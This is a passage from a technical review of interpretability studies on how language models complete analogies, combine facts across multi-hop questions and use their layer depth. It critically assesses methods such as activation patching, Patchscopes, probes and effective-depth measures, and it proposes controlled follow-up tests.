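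When the swap doesn't correct a failed analogy, the fault can't lie only in the states of the second term and *as*. Because of causal attention, those states are identical to the ones in the successful analogy that supplied the pair, where they were enough to produce a correct answer for another third term. The failure must therefore involve how the model combines them with the new third term, which supports the claim that application is a separate difficulty. The result also suggests that patching *as* strengthens a signal for later tokens to use, rather than repairing a defective state.

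A successful patch shows that the copied state, together with the rest of the prompt, is sufficient for the right answer. It does not show which part of the state was responsible, since the state of *Arthur Conan Doyle* contains the author's identity as well as any relation. It also does not show that the model uses this route when it answers correctly without a patch. Overwriting the state of *as* might help by removing misleading information, regardless of what replaces it.

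Copying in the state of an unrelated word would test that possibility. Diera and Scherp used a similar control when they inserted features associated with word relations into hidden states. Changing random features had less than 10% of the effect of changing the selected ones.

Reporting the best combination of layers also inflates the result. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 combinations. If each one truly corrected 20% of 200 failures and the results were independent, the best combination would reach about 29% by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is probably smaller, and the regular pattern across layers is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing the layers on half of the failures and testing them on the other half would give a fairer figure.

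Between 38% and 50% of failures remained wrong after both steps. The models produced the necessary facts when a question named the relation in words, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain these failures. The relation may not have reached the third term, or a more familiar association with that term may have outweighed it. Decoding the third term in these cases, with a prompt that doesn't contain the answer, could help distinguish these two explanations. The researchers may also have patched the wrong position.

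### Analogies between stories

Stories test whether a model can match a whole set of relations. Lee and colleagues gave their 360 story questions to instruction-trained models. Llama-2-13B-chat chose the analogous target over the distractor in both orders for 150 questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 197 and Gemma-2-9B-it for 219. A model that guessed independently each time would choose the target in both orders for about 90 questions.

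The researchers then paired each source story with its target and with its distractor, and trained linear probes on the output of every attention head to tell the two kinds of pair apart. In Qwen, the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the middle layers represent analogical structure in a form that a linear probe can separate from shared wording.

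The probe could have succeeded without detecting any analogy. The distractors share many nouns with the source and the targets share few, so a probe that measures only repeated words could separate them. The original dataset has two random stories for each source, which Lee and colleagues left out. These stories are neither analogous to the source nor chosen for similar nouns, so including them would show whether the probe detects analogies or just a lack of shared words.

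*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probing with prompting. In open models, probes detected rhetorical analogies significantly better than prompting did, but both methods performed similarly poorly on analogies between narratives.

Lee and colleagues also measured whether individual tokens in two stories correspond. At each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between every token in the source and every token in the other story. Two tokens are a *mutual best match* if each is the other's most similar token. For stories with m and n tokens, the *Mutual Alignment Score* is:

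score = number of mutual best matches / min(m, n)

Take a source with the tokens *water*, *house* and *pipe* and a target with *air* and *lungs*, and invent these similarities:

| | *air* | *lungs* |
|---|---|---|
| *water* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *house* | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| *pipe* | 0.6 | 0.3 |

*Water* and *air* are each other's best match, and so are *house* and *lungs*. The best match for *pipe* is *air*, but *air* is closer to *water*, so *pipe* and *air* don't count as a pair. The score is 2/2, or 1.

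When the model answered correctly, the source aligned better with the target than with the distractor at every layer, even though the target shares few words with the source. The gap was largest in the middle layers. When the model answered incorrectly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers and only slightly better with the target in the middle layers.

The score counts any mutual match, including two full stops or two uses of *the*, and does not check whether the matched words play the same role in their stories. The difference in alignment between right and wrong answers may also come from the stories, because some distractors are probably more like their source than others. That similarity would raise their alignment and make the question harder. Lee and colleagues did not intervene on the stories' hidden states, so it is unknown whether alignment helps the model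 choose.

### What a single turning angle leaves out

Pandey and colleagues summarise each analogy with a mean turning angle. This number cannot separate finding a relation from applying it, because mean pooling removes information about which token changed.

If one layer added a vector for the relation, (0, 2), to the state of *queen* in *king is to queen as man is to*, the average over the eight tokens would move by (0, 0.25). The average would move by the same amount if the layer added the vector to *man* instead. The relation would reach the word it applies to only in the second case, but the pooled paths, and therefore their turning angles, would be identical in both.

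Averaging the angles across layers also discards depth. Equally sharp turns at layers 3 and 10 contribute equally to the mean, although Lee and colleagues' results for the second and third terms differ by layer. The angle also doesn't show what a layer adds. A model that adds the wrong relation may bend the path as much as one that adds the right relation.

A more useful test would compare analogies the model completes correctly with ones it gets wrong that have the same first pair, measuring the layer paths of the third term and the final *to* separately.

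## Multi-step questions: answers and decoded intermediate steps

To answer a multi-step question, a model has to go from one fact to another. For example, completing *The spouse of the performer of Imagine is* means getting from the song to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Each step is called a *hop*, and Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions, is the *bridge entity*. A model that writes out its reasoning can write Lennon's name and then read it back, but a model that has to answer immediately must make both hops inside its layers.

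### Answering without written steps

Models often know both facts needed to answer a question but fail to combine them. Press and colleagues (2023) named this the compositionality gap, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). The size of the gap depends on the kind of fact. On SOCRATES, a dataset Yang and colleagues built to exclude shortcuts, the best models of 2024 correctly answered up to 80% of questions when the bridge entity (the intermediate answer linking the two facts) was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

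Even the successes are doubtful when the facts are real, because a model may have memorised the answer from training text that researchers can't search. To avoid this problem, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains of facts, such as *Russ is married to Hay* and *Hay was born in Showing*. They trained four models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

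All four models learned the separate facts and could often combine them when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to answer immediately, for example by naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse, they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out chains.

The order in which a model stores facts might explain this failure. If Llama 3 stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy on the held-out questions stayed at chance. They also tried rewarding the model for making the bridge entity readable at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions,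 but not for new ones.

The model did better at combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on facts such as *Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala*, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of such questions correctly, clearly above chance. It got only about 65% of the real facts right when asked about them separately, so it combined the two facts in roughly 31% of the cases where it could have (0.20/0.65). This is strong evidence that the model combined the facts itself, because no training text could have linked the fictional Nadia to Scala's creator.

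Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. They suspect that training on *Russ is married to Hay* produces a vector suited to writing *Hay* but not to looking up anything else about Hay. The same should be true of Scala, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Llama 3 also beat chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing together lets the model link Russ to Showing directly.

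Newer models do better on real facts. Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested one model each from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains, all three models scored at least 94% on questions of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance.

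Recalling the facts from memory was much harder. Accuracy was 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% from four hops on, although the models knew every fact. If each hop after the first succeeded 64% of the time, independently of the others, accuracy at four hops would be 0.64³, or 26%. Accuracy therefore falls faster than it would if each added hop carried the same independent risk of failure. Informal estimates suggest that the number of hops models can manage is still rising, with GPT-5.6 Sol at two or three and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, at four or five when some of the facts are fairly rare.

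### Questions a model cannot answer

A question tests multi-step processing only if the model takes the steps. Suppose a small model continues *All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins* with *are mammals*. It may just have repeated the words that followed *Dolphins* earlier. If so, its layer path still has a length and a turning angle, but neither measures how the model combines two facts.

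This is a serious concern for prompt sets like the one Pandey and colleagues used on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested much larger models, with eight billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, on what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then pairs each of three other people with one of the first three, as in *Dora was born in the same year as Ann*. It then asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with other wordings or answer formats.

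Llama 3 8B combined facts from the prompt in Balesni and colleagues' tests, so small size alone does not rule out multi-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B may be able to answer some of the multi-step questions that Pandey and colleagues used. But they averaged the turning angles over all 30 of these questions, so the averages mix any questions the model solved with those it did not.

A wrong answer does not show that a model took no steps either, because it may have found the bridge entity and failed afterwards.

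### The hop-by-hop hypothesis

The natural guess is that a model finds the bridge entity first and the answer in later layers. If F stands for looking up a fact, the example becomes:

F(F(*Imagine*, performer), spouse) = F(*John Lennon*, spouse) = *Yoko Ono*

Lennon should therefore become readable at an earlier layer than Ono.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found early support for this in Vicuna 13B. For the prompt *The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script*, they took the hidden state at the end, which should represent Microsoft, and inserted it just after *The current CEO of*. The model answered 9 of their 46 questions correctly without the inserted state and 23 with it. However, they counted a question as correct if any combination of source and target layers worked.

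In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis in six models, with 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. To filter out shortcuts, they dropped any question the model could answer without the song or without the first relation. They then used Patchscopes at two positions, the end of *Imagine* and the last token of the prompt. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly. The percentages show how often it became readable at all.

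| Model | Bridge entity at end of *Imagine* | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
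| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at the end of *Imagine* before the answer appears at the last token, as the hypothesis predicts. The middle column fits the hypothesis less well, because in three of the four Llama models the answer becomes readable at the last token before the bridge entity does. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't prove that the order is reversed in any one question. But the bridge entity may not have to reach the last token in a readable form.

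Biran and colleagues also blocked the last token from attending to the end of *Imagine*, seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity in the information the last token received. In 78% to 97% of correct answers, at least one of three tests showed critical information passing between the two positions, mainly in the middle layers.

They propose that models fail when they identify the bridge entity too late, because the second look-up then happens in upper layers that may not contain the necessary fact. In four of the six models, the bridge entity did appear later in failures than in successes, though in one of those four the difference was only 0.2 layers.

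To test the idea, they developed *back-patching*. They took a state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue, so it had more layers to finish the question. This corrected 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position.

Those rates are upper limits, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would do so for 39% of questions. The real rate of accidental successes is probably lower, because neighbouring layers give similar results. The method also preserved every correct answer, but an answer counted as preserved if at least one pair still produced it.

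### Changing the bridge entity

Replacing one bridge entity with another is a more specific test. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as *The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is*. At the last token, they replaced the representation of France with that of China and checked whether the answer changed to the renminbi. Separately, they replaced the relation *official currency* with *capital*, which should change the answer to Paris.

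Changing the entity produced the expected answer in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B, while changing the relation did so in only 56% and 55%. The entity result is good evidence that a model can use a bridge entity at the last token to find an answer, provided the inserted state represents China without already containing *renminbi*. Otherwise, the model would only have to copy the answer.

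Yao and colleagues divided the failures on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions into two groups, based on whether the model ever used the same second fact successfully in another two-hop question. In both groups, the model gave both facts correctly on their own.

| Readable with Patchscopes (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | Correct answers | Failures, second fact used elsewhere | Failures, second fact never used |
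|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity at end of first hop | 63%, 71% | 75%, 74% | 49%, 47% |
| Bridge entity at last token | 68%, 53% | 60%, 64% | 18%, 19% |
| Second relation at last token | 67%, 76% | 49%, 75% | 28%, 45% |
| Answer at last token | 57%, 71% | 23%, 39% | 18%, 25% |

The bridge entity was readable at the end of the first hop more often when the model had used the second fact elsewhere than when it answered correctly. In Qwen, the same was true at the last token. Yet the model usually didn't go on to give the answer, so it doesn't necessarily use a bridge entity that is readable.

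Yao and colleagues think the bridge entity's signal was too weak in these cases and never reached the last token in the other group. Their interventions fit this explanation. Back-patching worked better when the bridge entity was already at the last token, while copying it there from the end of the first hop usually worked better when it wasn't.

The same problem appears when researchers change a fact by editing a model's weights. After an edit with ROME, which changes weights in the early layers, Llama 3 8B got 87% of individual steps right but only 18% of multi-step questions. When Yao and colleagues instead trained the model on tasks that used the new fact as one of several steps, it got 57% of multi-step questions right. Practice with multi-step questions could explain part of the gain, regardless of which layers the model uses.

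### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

Two-hop questions may be too short to reveal other routes to an answer, so in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. They tested GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers), using only questions from each model's correct group. If a model works hop by hop, the first bridge entity should become readable at the *subject token* (the end of the starting entity's name) before the final answer appears at the last token.

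The table gives the average first layer for each, with the bridge entity before the answer.

| Questions | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.35, 8.38 | 4.61, 10.11 |
| Three hops | 3.60, 5.05 | 4.08, 4.64 |
| Four hops | 5.37, 9.47 | 5.61, 4.24 |
| Four hops, filtered across all questions | 4.89, 11.93 | 5.93, 5.76 |
| Four hops, filtered within each question | 4.58, 11.57 | 5.88, 5.10 |

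In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question appears 1.37 layers before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion* and conclude that hop-by-hop processing cannot be a general explanation. The model would have to do four look-ups in a row within about four layers for the answer to appear that early.

In GPT-J, answers appear after the first bridge entity at every number of hops, by about four layers for four-hop questions, so it does not show this inversion. At the last token of a four-hop question, though, GPT-J's three bridge entities first appear at layers 13.0, 11.7 and 10.3 on average and the answer at 9.5, the reverse of their order in the chain. Llama 3 shows the same reversal much more strongly, at layers 19.4, 13.2, 6.1 and 4.2. This reversal alone doesn't contradict the hop-by-hop hypothesis, because the model could find the bridge entities at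 earlier tokens. Only one model and one question length therefore support the claim that the answer comes before the first bridge entity.

Another problem with these averages is that they include only the questions in which Patchscopes found the entity, so the two averages in a pair can come from different sets of questions. Liu and colleagues address this for Llama 3 by counting only questions in which both entities were readable.

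| Questions for Llama 3 8B | Both entities readable | Answer earlier | Same layer | Bridge entity earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 258 of 609 | 37% | 5% | 57% |
| Three hops | 185 of 330 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Four hops | 116 of 275 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

A few extreme questions therefore don't account for the four-hop result. But more than half of the four-hop questions are missing from this comparison, and Patchscopes may fail more often for some kinds of entity than others. In the two-hop row, the answer comes first in 37% of questions, although on average it clearly comes later. Either the model often departs from the hop-by-hop order even with two hops, or the measurement of the first layer is very noisy.

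### Noise in the first readable layer

Patchscopes readings from early layers are unreliable because the states contain little context. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the model may produce common entities such as countries and cities, which can match the correct entity by accident. Searching for the first match makes this worse, since one accidental match in an early layer is recorded instead of the first real match.

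Suppose that the answer really becomes readable at layer N, and that each earlier layer has a probability q of producing it by accident. The average first match is then at layer:

[1 − (1 − q)^N] / q

If N is 15 and q is 5%, the average falls from 15 to 10.7. If q is 20%, it falls to 4.8, close to the 4.24 that Liu and colleagues report. For a common answer, q could be that high. In Biran and colleagues' version of Patchscopes, which Liu and colleagues adopt, each state goes into every layer of the second prompt, and the model writes three texts each time. That makes 96 texts per state in a 32-layer model, so one accidental match in about 430 texts would produce a q of 20%.

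Accidents would affect the answer more than the first bridge entity, which appears early anyway, so they could reverse the order even if the model worked hop by hop. To explain why the inversion grows, they would also have to be more common for four-hop answers than for two-hop ones. This might happen if longer questions more often end in countries or other common entities.

Liu and colleagues respond by discarding the 90% of texts least similar to the original question, either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remains under both filters, but the gap shrinks from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with the dataset-wide filter and 0.78 with the per-question filter. The 0.17-layer gap is too small to be strong evidence of an inversion.

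The filters also can't remove every chance match. A text about France may resemble a question about a country even if the state didn't contain France. A more direct control would count how often each state yields the answer to a different question of the same type. If the states of a question about France produce *Japan* almost as often as *France*, the early readings are mostly noise.

### Recall and extraction

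Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a *recall-and-extract* account. Feed-forward blocks in the early layers recall many facts that fit the context, with varying strength and at several tokens at once. Attention in the deeper layers then selects what is relevant to the answer. The last token can therefore hold the final answer early, through a direct association, before the model has found the intermediate steps.

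In this account, the probability of an answer is a sum over different paths:

P(answer) = Σ P(path) × P(answer given path)

Direct recall might matter more for longer questions. Suppose a model follows the hops 60% of the time, succeeding at each hop with probability 0.8, and otherwise tries to recall the answer directly, succeeding with probability 0.5. For two hops, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.58, and direct recall accounts for 34% of the correct answers. For four hops, accuracy falls to 0.45 and direct recall's share rises to 45%.

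This account allows for either order of entities, so it is harder to disprove than the hop-by-hop hypothesis. It also explains back-patching differently. Biran and colleagues think back-patching gives the model time to finish the second hop, whereas Liu and colleagues think it strengthens the early recall of the answer. The correction rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

Early direct recall is also hard to distinguish from a shortcut. Even when the model is required to know every step, it can still link the starting entity to the answer in some other way. If such links are common in MQuAKE's four-hop questions, the inversion may show how Llama 3 avoids multi-step processing rather than how it performs it.

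To test whether early states at the last token affect the answer, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally and then again with random noise added to the starting entity's embedding. They copied one state at a time from the noisy run into the normal run and measured the effect on the correct answer:

effect = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, run with the copied state)

In GPT-J, copying early states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than copying states at the subject token, and this effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, copying states at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than copying them at the subject token. The causal evidence for early recall is therefore stronger in GPT-J than in Llama 3, although the answer comes before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3.

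The test also doesn't show what the early states contain. The noise affects only the starting entity, so a copied state at the last token differs from the original only in information that depends on that entity. That information could be the final answer, the entity's name, or the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call their interpretation of these early signals hypothesis-driven, and they tested no model larger than eight billion parameters.

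The swaps by Yao and colleagues and the order in Biran and colleagues' six models make it plausible that models reach many correct answers to two-hop questions hop by hop, though this is probably not the only route. Repeating the swap on Llama 3's four-hop questions would test whether this extends to longer chains. A researcher could replace the first bridge entity at the subject token around layer 6, after any early recall at the last token. The model should switch to the answer that follows from the new entity if it follows the hops, but mostly keep the old answer if it relies on early recall.

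## Whether harder problems use more layers

A model that works through a question one hop at a time should need more layers for four hops than for two, because each look-up depends on the result of the one before. Pandey and colleagues similarly assume that a longer or more bent path across the layers is a sign of harder computation. But every prompt passes through every layer, so researchers first have to define what counts as using a layer.

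### Measures of layer use

One approach examines the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. If layer l adds v(l) to a token's state h(l − 1), then:

relative size = |v(l)| / |h(l − 1)|

direction = cos[v(l), h(l − 1)]

For example, adding (0, 2), (−2, 0) or (2, 0) to the state (10, 0) gives a relative size of 0.2 each time, but directions of 0, −1 and 1. These directions suggest that the layer is writing something new, erasing something or strengthening what is already there, respectively. A layer can also do two of these at once. Adding (−2, 2) both erases and writes something new, but its direction of −0.71 indicates only the erasure.

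To find out whether later layers depend on layer s, a researcher can run the same prompt again with layer s skipped, so that it adds nothing. If v′(l) is what layer l adds in the second run, then:

effect of s on l = |v(l) − v′(l)| / |v(l)|

An effect of 0 means that layer l adds the same vector either way, so what it adds doesn't depend on the output of layer s. The researcher can also measure how much the output probabilities change.

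A third approach uses the logit lens to find the depth at which the model's prediction comes to resemble its final one.

A model's *effective depth* is how far through its layers it is still building new information, rather than refining a prediction it has mostly formed. Effective depth has no standard formula, and different measures can give very different values for the same model.

### Smaller contributions from later layers

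*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 model families. Its main results come from running Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The relative size of each layer's addition dropped sharply near the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, the additions changed from mostly erasing existing information to strengthening it.

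Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. For most layers in the second half, skipping the layer only at earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens. The researchers conclude that these layers refine the current prediction and produce few results that the model reuses.

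Deeper models still do better overall. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones performed better, even after accounting for width. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026), transformers with more layers learned to handle longer sequences. But a deeper model may be more capable without using more of its layers for harder questions.

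To test whether it does, Csordás and colleagues computed a *depth score*, where e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later tokens:

depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

The experiment used 20 random questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE and each difficulty level in MATH, a set of complex mathematics problems. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty level in either model family.

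They also replaced a single token's state at one layer with an average state, to see up to which layer the model needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, so later steps of the calculation did not seem to use later layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but the number again seemed fixed. In the 32-billion-parameter version, early layers hardly used one another's output from previous tokens, and the model started combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

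The depth score could miss a real effect. Suppose a ten-layer model has an e(l) of 1 in layers 1 to 5 and 0.2 in layers 6 to 10, which gives a score of 3.8. If harder questions tripled the effect of layer 8, the score would rise only to 4.1, which might not be detectable with 20 questions per level. The score also leaves out anything a layer does only for the token it is currently predicting, such as completing the last hop just before a one-word answer.

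In a separate experiment, the researchers trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. The experiment tested only one pair of models, but *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports the same pattern in transformers of different depths trained on artificial data.

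### Effective depth from everyday language to contest mathematics

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family on three benchmarks, HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K, and AIME24 (a high-school mathematics contest). Some of the models had further training on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives effective depth on the three benchmarks, in that order, under three definitions.

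| Effective depth is the layer where | Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Same model trained on long reasoning | 1.5B model trained on long reasoning (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions change from erasing to strengthening | 43, 46, 46 | 42, 42, 46 | 17, 16, 17 |
| Divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 60, 57, 59 | 58, 55, 57 | 20, 1, 24 |
| Overlap with the final top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | 61, 59, 60 | 61, 58, 58 | 23, 23, 24 |

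Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more layers for harder tasks. Training on long reasoning did not increase effective depth either, so models trained this way probably do better because they write more text, not because they do more within each pass through the layers.

The measures of effective depth are crude. On GSM8K, the smallest model in the table has an effective depth of 1 by one definition and 23 by another, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability. Under the first definition, effective depth was higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and lower in two. From GSM8K to the much harder AIME24, it rose in three models and fell in four. This measure may reflect the difference between everyday language and mathematics, but it doesn't consistently separate easy mathematics from hard.

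### Differences between tokens

An average over a whole answer can hide large differences between its tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) followed predictions through the layers of four models, using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Function words and punctuation reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. In multi-token answers such as *New York City*, the first token took more layers than the others.

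The result for function words is partly due to chance, because early layers tend to predict common tokens whatever the context. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens account for over 75% of first-layer predictions but only about a third of final ones. The result for names is better evidence that predictable tokens need fewer layers, although predictability is different from the number of reasoning steps.

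*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of tokens in a written solution that settle only in about the last 15% of layers. Solutions with a higher share tended to be correct more often, with an average correlation of 0.69. If late settling were mainly a sign of a hard question, it should accompany errors instead. However, each correlation is based on just five groups of solutions, and the values range from −0.66 to 0.98.

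### Family stories with two to ten hops

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty more precisely, using CLUTRR, a program that generates short stories about family relations. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends with *Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's*, and the correct next word is *daughter*. The stories had two to ten hops and no irrelevant sentences, with 100 test stories for each number of hops. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to finish its computation in one pass.

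The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way through each network. In most smaller models, accuracy stayed poor and started to rise at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started to rise several layers earlier for problems with few hops than for those with many.

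Part of this difference could come from lower accuracy on long chains. Suppose accuracy rises steadily over the same eight layers for short and long chains, but reaches 80% for short chains and only 20% for long ones. The short chains would reach 10% after one layer and the long ones after four, even though the model started and finished both at the same layers.

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to follow information between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, such as *brother* to *father*, then restored the original state at one token and layer. If D is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, then:

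recovery = [D(patched) − D(changed)] / [D(original) − D(changed)]

If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5. High recovery at the last token means information about the relation has already reached that token.

In longer stories, information usually left the changed word at an earlier layer. On average, it also reached the last token earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations. The tests used at most 30 stories per setting and included ones the model answered incorrectly, as long as the change to the story altered its prediction.

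The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. *Full fine-tuning* changes all of a model's weights, while *LoRA* trains small additions to them, here only in the attention blocks. Both kinds of model learned the task.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at which the answer becomes readable | Similar for all numbers of hops | Later for longer chains, especially in larger models |
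| Movement of information between tokens | Starts earlier and finishes later for longer chains | The same, over many more layers |
| Stories with 11 to 15 hops | Solved without loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| General language ability | Mostly kept, except in smaller Pythia models | Lost |

The result for full fine-tuning is the clearest evidence that a model can use more depth for harder questions. Lower accuracy is less likely to explain this result, because these models learned to solve stories of every length used in training. But they could no longer model ordinary text, so the result is weak evidence of how general-purpose models work.

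### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues give two main reasons for the disagreement. First, the earlier studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer. If one token in a 50-token answer settles five layers later, the average shifts by only 0.1 layers. Second, the earlier studies defined difficulty levels more loosely. HellaSwag and AIME24, for example, differ in subject, format and length as well as difficulty.

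This explanation fits Hu and colleagues' study better than Csordás and colleagues' test on MQuAKE, which also varied the number of hops and used short answers. When Curth and colleagues repeated the measurements of size and direction on their own stories, pretrained models showed only small, inconsistent differences between short and long chains, even at the last token alone. So the choice of measure matters as well as the choice of task. After fine-tuning, the additions for longer chains were clearly closer to right angles with the existing state, which suggests more new computation.

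Together, the three studies support only a weak tendency for some larger pretrained models to use more layers for longer chains of reasoning. Training on the task can strengthen this tendency.

### Layer paths as a measure of difficulty

If the bend or length of a layer path measures difficulty, it should increase with each added hop within one kind of question, at least while the model can still answer. None of the three studies measured turning angles, and the closest evidence on path length is the size of each layer's addition. In Curth and colleagues' pretrained models, additions were slightly larger for longer chains in some middle and later layers, but only when averaged over all tokens, not at the last token, where the model has to produce the answer.

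Settling at a later layer would not necessarily make the path longer or more bent, because a turn can move to a later layer without changing the path's length or average turning angle. A layer can also add something in a new direction without bending the path. If the state starts at (10, 0) and two successive layers each add (0, 1), both additions are nearly at right angles to the state, but the path is straight.

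The closest positive result is for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained such models with up to six loops. When an arithmetic problem had more operations, the hidden states took more loops to stop changing. But problems with more operations are also longer, and the training, unlike that of ordinary language models, favored finishing easy problems early because it rewarded correct answers after every loop.

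Pandey and colleagues compared kinds of prompt, not levels of difficulty. Multi-step questions had the longest and most bent paths. French sentences might bend the path more than English ones without being harder for the model. To show that the path measures difficulty, the researchers would need a separate measure of difficulty, such as the number of hops or the error rate, that varies within each kind of prompt. They suggest that turning angles could flag hard questions as a model runs, but call this a hypothesis for future work.

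The choice of models is another problem. Curth and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found little evidence in most smaller models that harder stories needed more layers.

### A test that varies only the number of hops

CLUTRR stories get longer with each hop, so even they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. The prompts below keep the length fixed by dividing four statements between two chains of command.

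| Hops | Statements | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Ann reports to Bob. Cat reports to Dan. Dan reports to Eve. Eve reports to Fay.* | *Bob* |
| 2 | *Ann reports to Bob. Bob reports to Cat. Dan reports to Eve. Eve reports to Fay.* | *Cat* |
| 3 | *Ann reports to Bob. Bob reports to Cat. Cat reports to Dan. Eve reports to Fay.* | *Dan* |

Each prompt ends with *The top boss above Ann is*. All three prompts have 22 words and the same six names, and two names appear twice in the statements. A researcher would use single-token names and shuffle both the names and the statements, so that the answer's position doesn't reveal the number of hops. Because the prompts are the same length, they don't need the statistical correction that Gjølbye and colleagues used.

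The arrangement of names still differs between versions. To control for this, the researcher can replace *top* with *next*, which makes the answer *Bob* every time and requires only one hop. The effect of the added hops on the turning angle at the last token is then:

effect = (top, 3 hops − top, 1 hop) − (next, 3 hops − next, 1 hop)

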